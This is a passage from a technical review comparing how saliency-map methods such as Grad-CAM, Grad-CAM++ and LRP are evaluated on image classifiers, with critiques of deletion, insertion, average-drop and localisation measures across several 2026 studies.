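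Three radiologists also read each scan twice, first without the heatmap and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. Since the heatmap always came second, some of the gain may have come from having already seen the scan. Even if the heatmap caused all of it, that would show that the map points to tumours, but not that it reflects how the network found them.

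### Grad-CAM against a random order

Two papers from 2026 ran deletion and insertion tests on Grad-CAM with almost the same procedure and got very different results. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, classified photographs of 38 hand signs. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, classified healthy and diseased radish, potato and pointed gourd plants. The two groups share two authors, their networks are similar and have just under 300,000 parameters each, and both tests used 200 images:

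| Images and ranking | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand signs, random order | 0.211 | 0.605 |
| Hand signs, Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |
| Hand signs, Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Plants, random order | 0.225 | 0.902 |
| Plants, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ | 0.340 to 0.356 | 0.925 to 0.932 |

On hand signs, Grad-CAM clearly beats the random order in both tests. On plants, it is barely better than the random order at insertion and clearly worse at deletion, where removing pixels at random lowers the probability faster.

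Mandal and colleagues explain that a leaf fills most of the picture and shows signs of disease all over, so cutting out one compact area leaves plenty of diseased leaf, whereas random deletion damages the texture everywhere. A hand in front of a busy classroom is the opposite case, because all the evidence is in one place. They conclude that insertion is the more informative test for images like the leaf. Their explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results, and a lead of 0.03 over random is weak evidence that the network used the highlighted area. Deleting a compact patch at a random position would be a better control than deleting scattered pixels, because it would do the same kind of damage as deleting the heatmap's patch.

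The deletion and insertion tests very likely replaced missing pixels in different ways, although both papers mention only a blurred baseline. A random order is still random when reversed, so with the same baseline its deletion and insertion areas should be about equal, but for plants they are 0.225 and 0.902. The random insertion score may be so high because a blurred leaf keeps its colour, and a few sharp pixels are then enough to recognise the disease. This score left little room for even an excellent heatmap to do better.

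Both papers also report the average drop, the percentage by which the class probability falls when the image is multiplied by the rescaled heatmap. For hand signs, the drop was 53.7% with Grad-CAM and 97.4% with Grad-CAM++. For plants, it was 41.5% and 61.6%. Both papers take the smaller drop as a sign that Grad-CAM is more faithful. But the measure favours broad maps. A map with the value 1 everywhere would leave the image unchanged and have a drop of zero, though it explains nothing. For hand signs, Grad-CAM also did better than Grad-CAM++ on deletion and insertion, so the case for it doesn't depend on the average drop.

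Each paper shows five images that its network misclassified, with Grad-CAM maps for the true class and the predicted class. In all ten images, both maps fell on the correct hand or leaf. These maps would do well in a localisation test, but they don't explain why the networks misclassified the images.

### Ninety versions of three networks

Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, tested how scores depend on the network. They trained VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, on three sets of 80 ImageNet classes. They saved each network at ten stages of training, with accuracies from about 10% to 80%, which gave 90 models. They ran Grad-CAM and CRAFT on each model. CRAFT finds recurring patterns in a network's activations and estimates how much each pattern matters to a class.

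Grad-CAM's faithfulness was measured by removing parts of the image and correlating the change in the prediction with the heatmap's values there. This correlation showed no consistent trend with accuracy for any of the three networks, though one might expect Grad-CAM to explain a well-trained network better than a poor one, since the well-trained network's filters respond to more meaningful patterns.

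Göller and colleagues conclude that more complex networks generally have more faithful explanations, especially as their accuracy rises. They base this on CRAFT, another explanation method, whose deletion and ROAR scores rose with accuracy for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt but not for VGG16. The conclusion doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, because Göller and colleagues didn't run these two tests on it.

They also measured how much the heatmaps change when the image changes slightly. Grad-CAM's maps became less stable as VGG16 and ResNet50 became more accurate, while ConvNeXt's stayed the most stable. The paper's abstract wrongly reports the opposite trend for ResNet50.

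VGG16's Grad-CAM maps were the most concentrated and the least stable. Map resolution may explain part of this. For images of the same size, VGG16's last convolutional layer has twice as many cells in each direction as ResNet50's, so each cell covers a quarter of the area. Comparing Grad-CAM across networks at the last convolutional layer therefore also means comparing maps of different resolutions.

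### Which comparisons carry over

In CLEVR-XAI, the methods ranked in nearly the same order for mass and rank accuracy and for simple and complex questions, so LRP's lead over Grad-CAM is well established for that network. On chest X-rays, Grad-CAM scored higher than LRP. One likely reason is the difference in measures. IoU rises as a map fills more of the abnormality, as Grad-CAM's smooth patches tend to, while any value that falls outside the object lowers mass accuracy. Small objects, a coarse grid and questions that select one object among several also lower Grad-CAM's scores in CLEVR-XAI.

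The ranking of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM also reverses between tests. Grad-CAM agreed better with occlusion in the experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues, but guided backpropagation was far better at locating the object in CLEVR-XAI. A sharp outline helps a lot when the score depends on exact edges, even if the same outline would appear for another class.

LRP's rules rank in almost the opposite order in the localisation test and the class test. The alpha-beta rule with $\beta = 0$ located objects best, but its maps are among those that depend least on the class. The epsilon rule, when applied in every layer, located objects very poorly, but with a tiny epsilon it is nearly the same as LRP-0, whose maps differ between classes. Choosing a rule by its localisation score is therefore likely to give one whose maps barely differ between classes.

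Grad-CAM's advantage over a random order held for insertion in both 2026 papers but not for deletion. This result is modest and comes from two closely related studies, but it does compare rankings on the same network and images. Most comparisons between Grad-CAM and relevance methods also compare a coarse map with a fine one. Averaging the relevance map over Grad-CAM's cells before scoring would remove this difference in resolution, so any remaining gap would be due to how the two methods assign importance.
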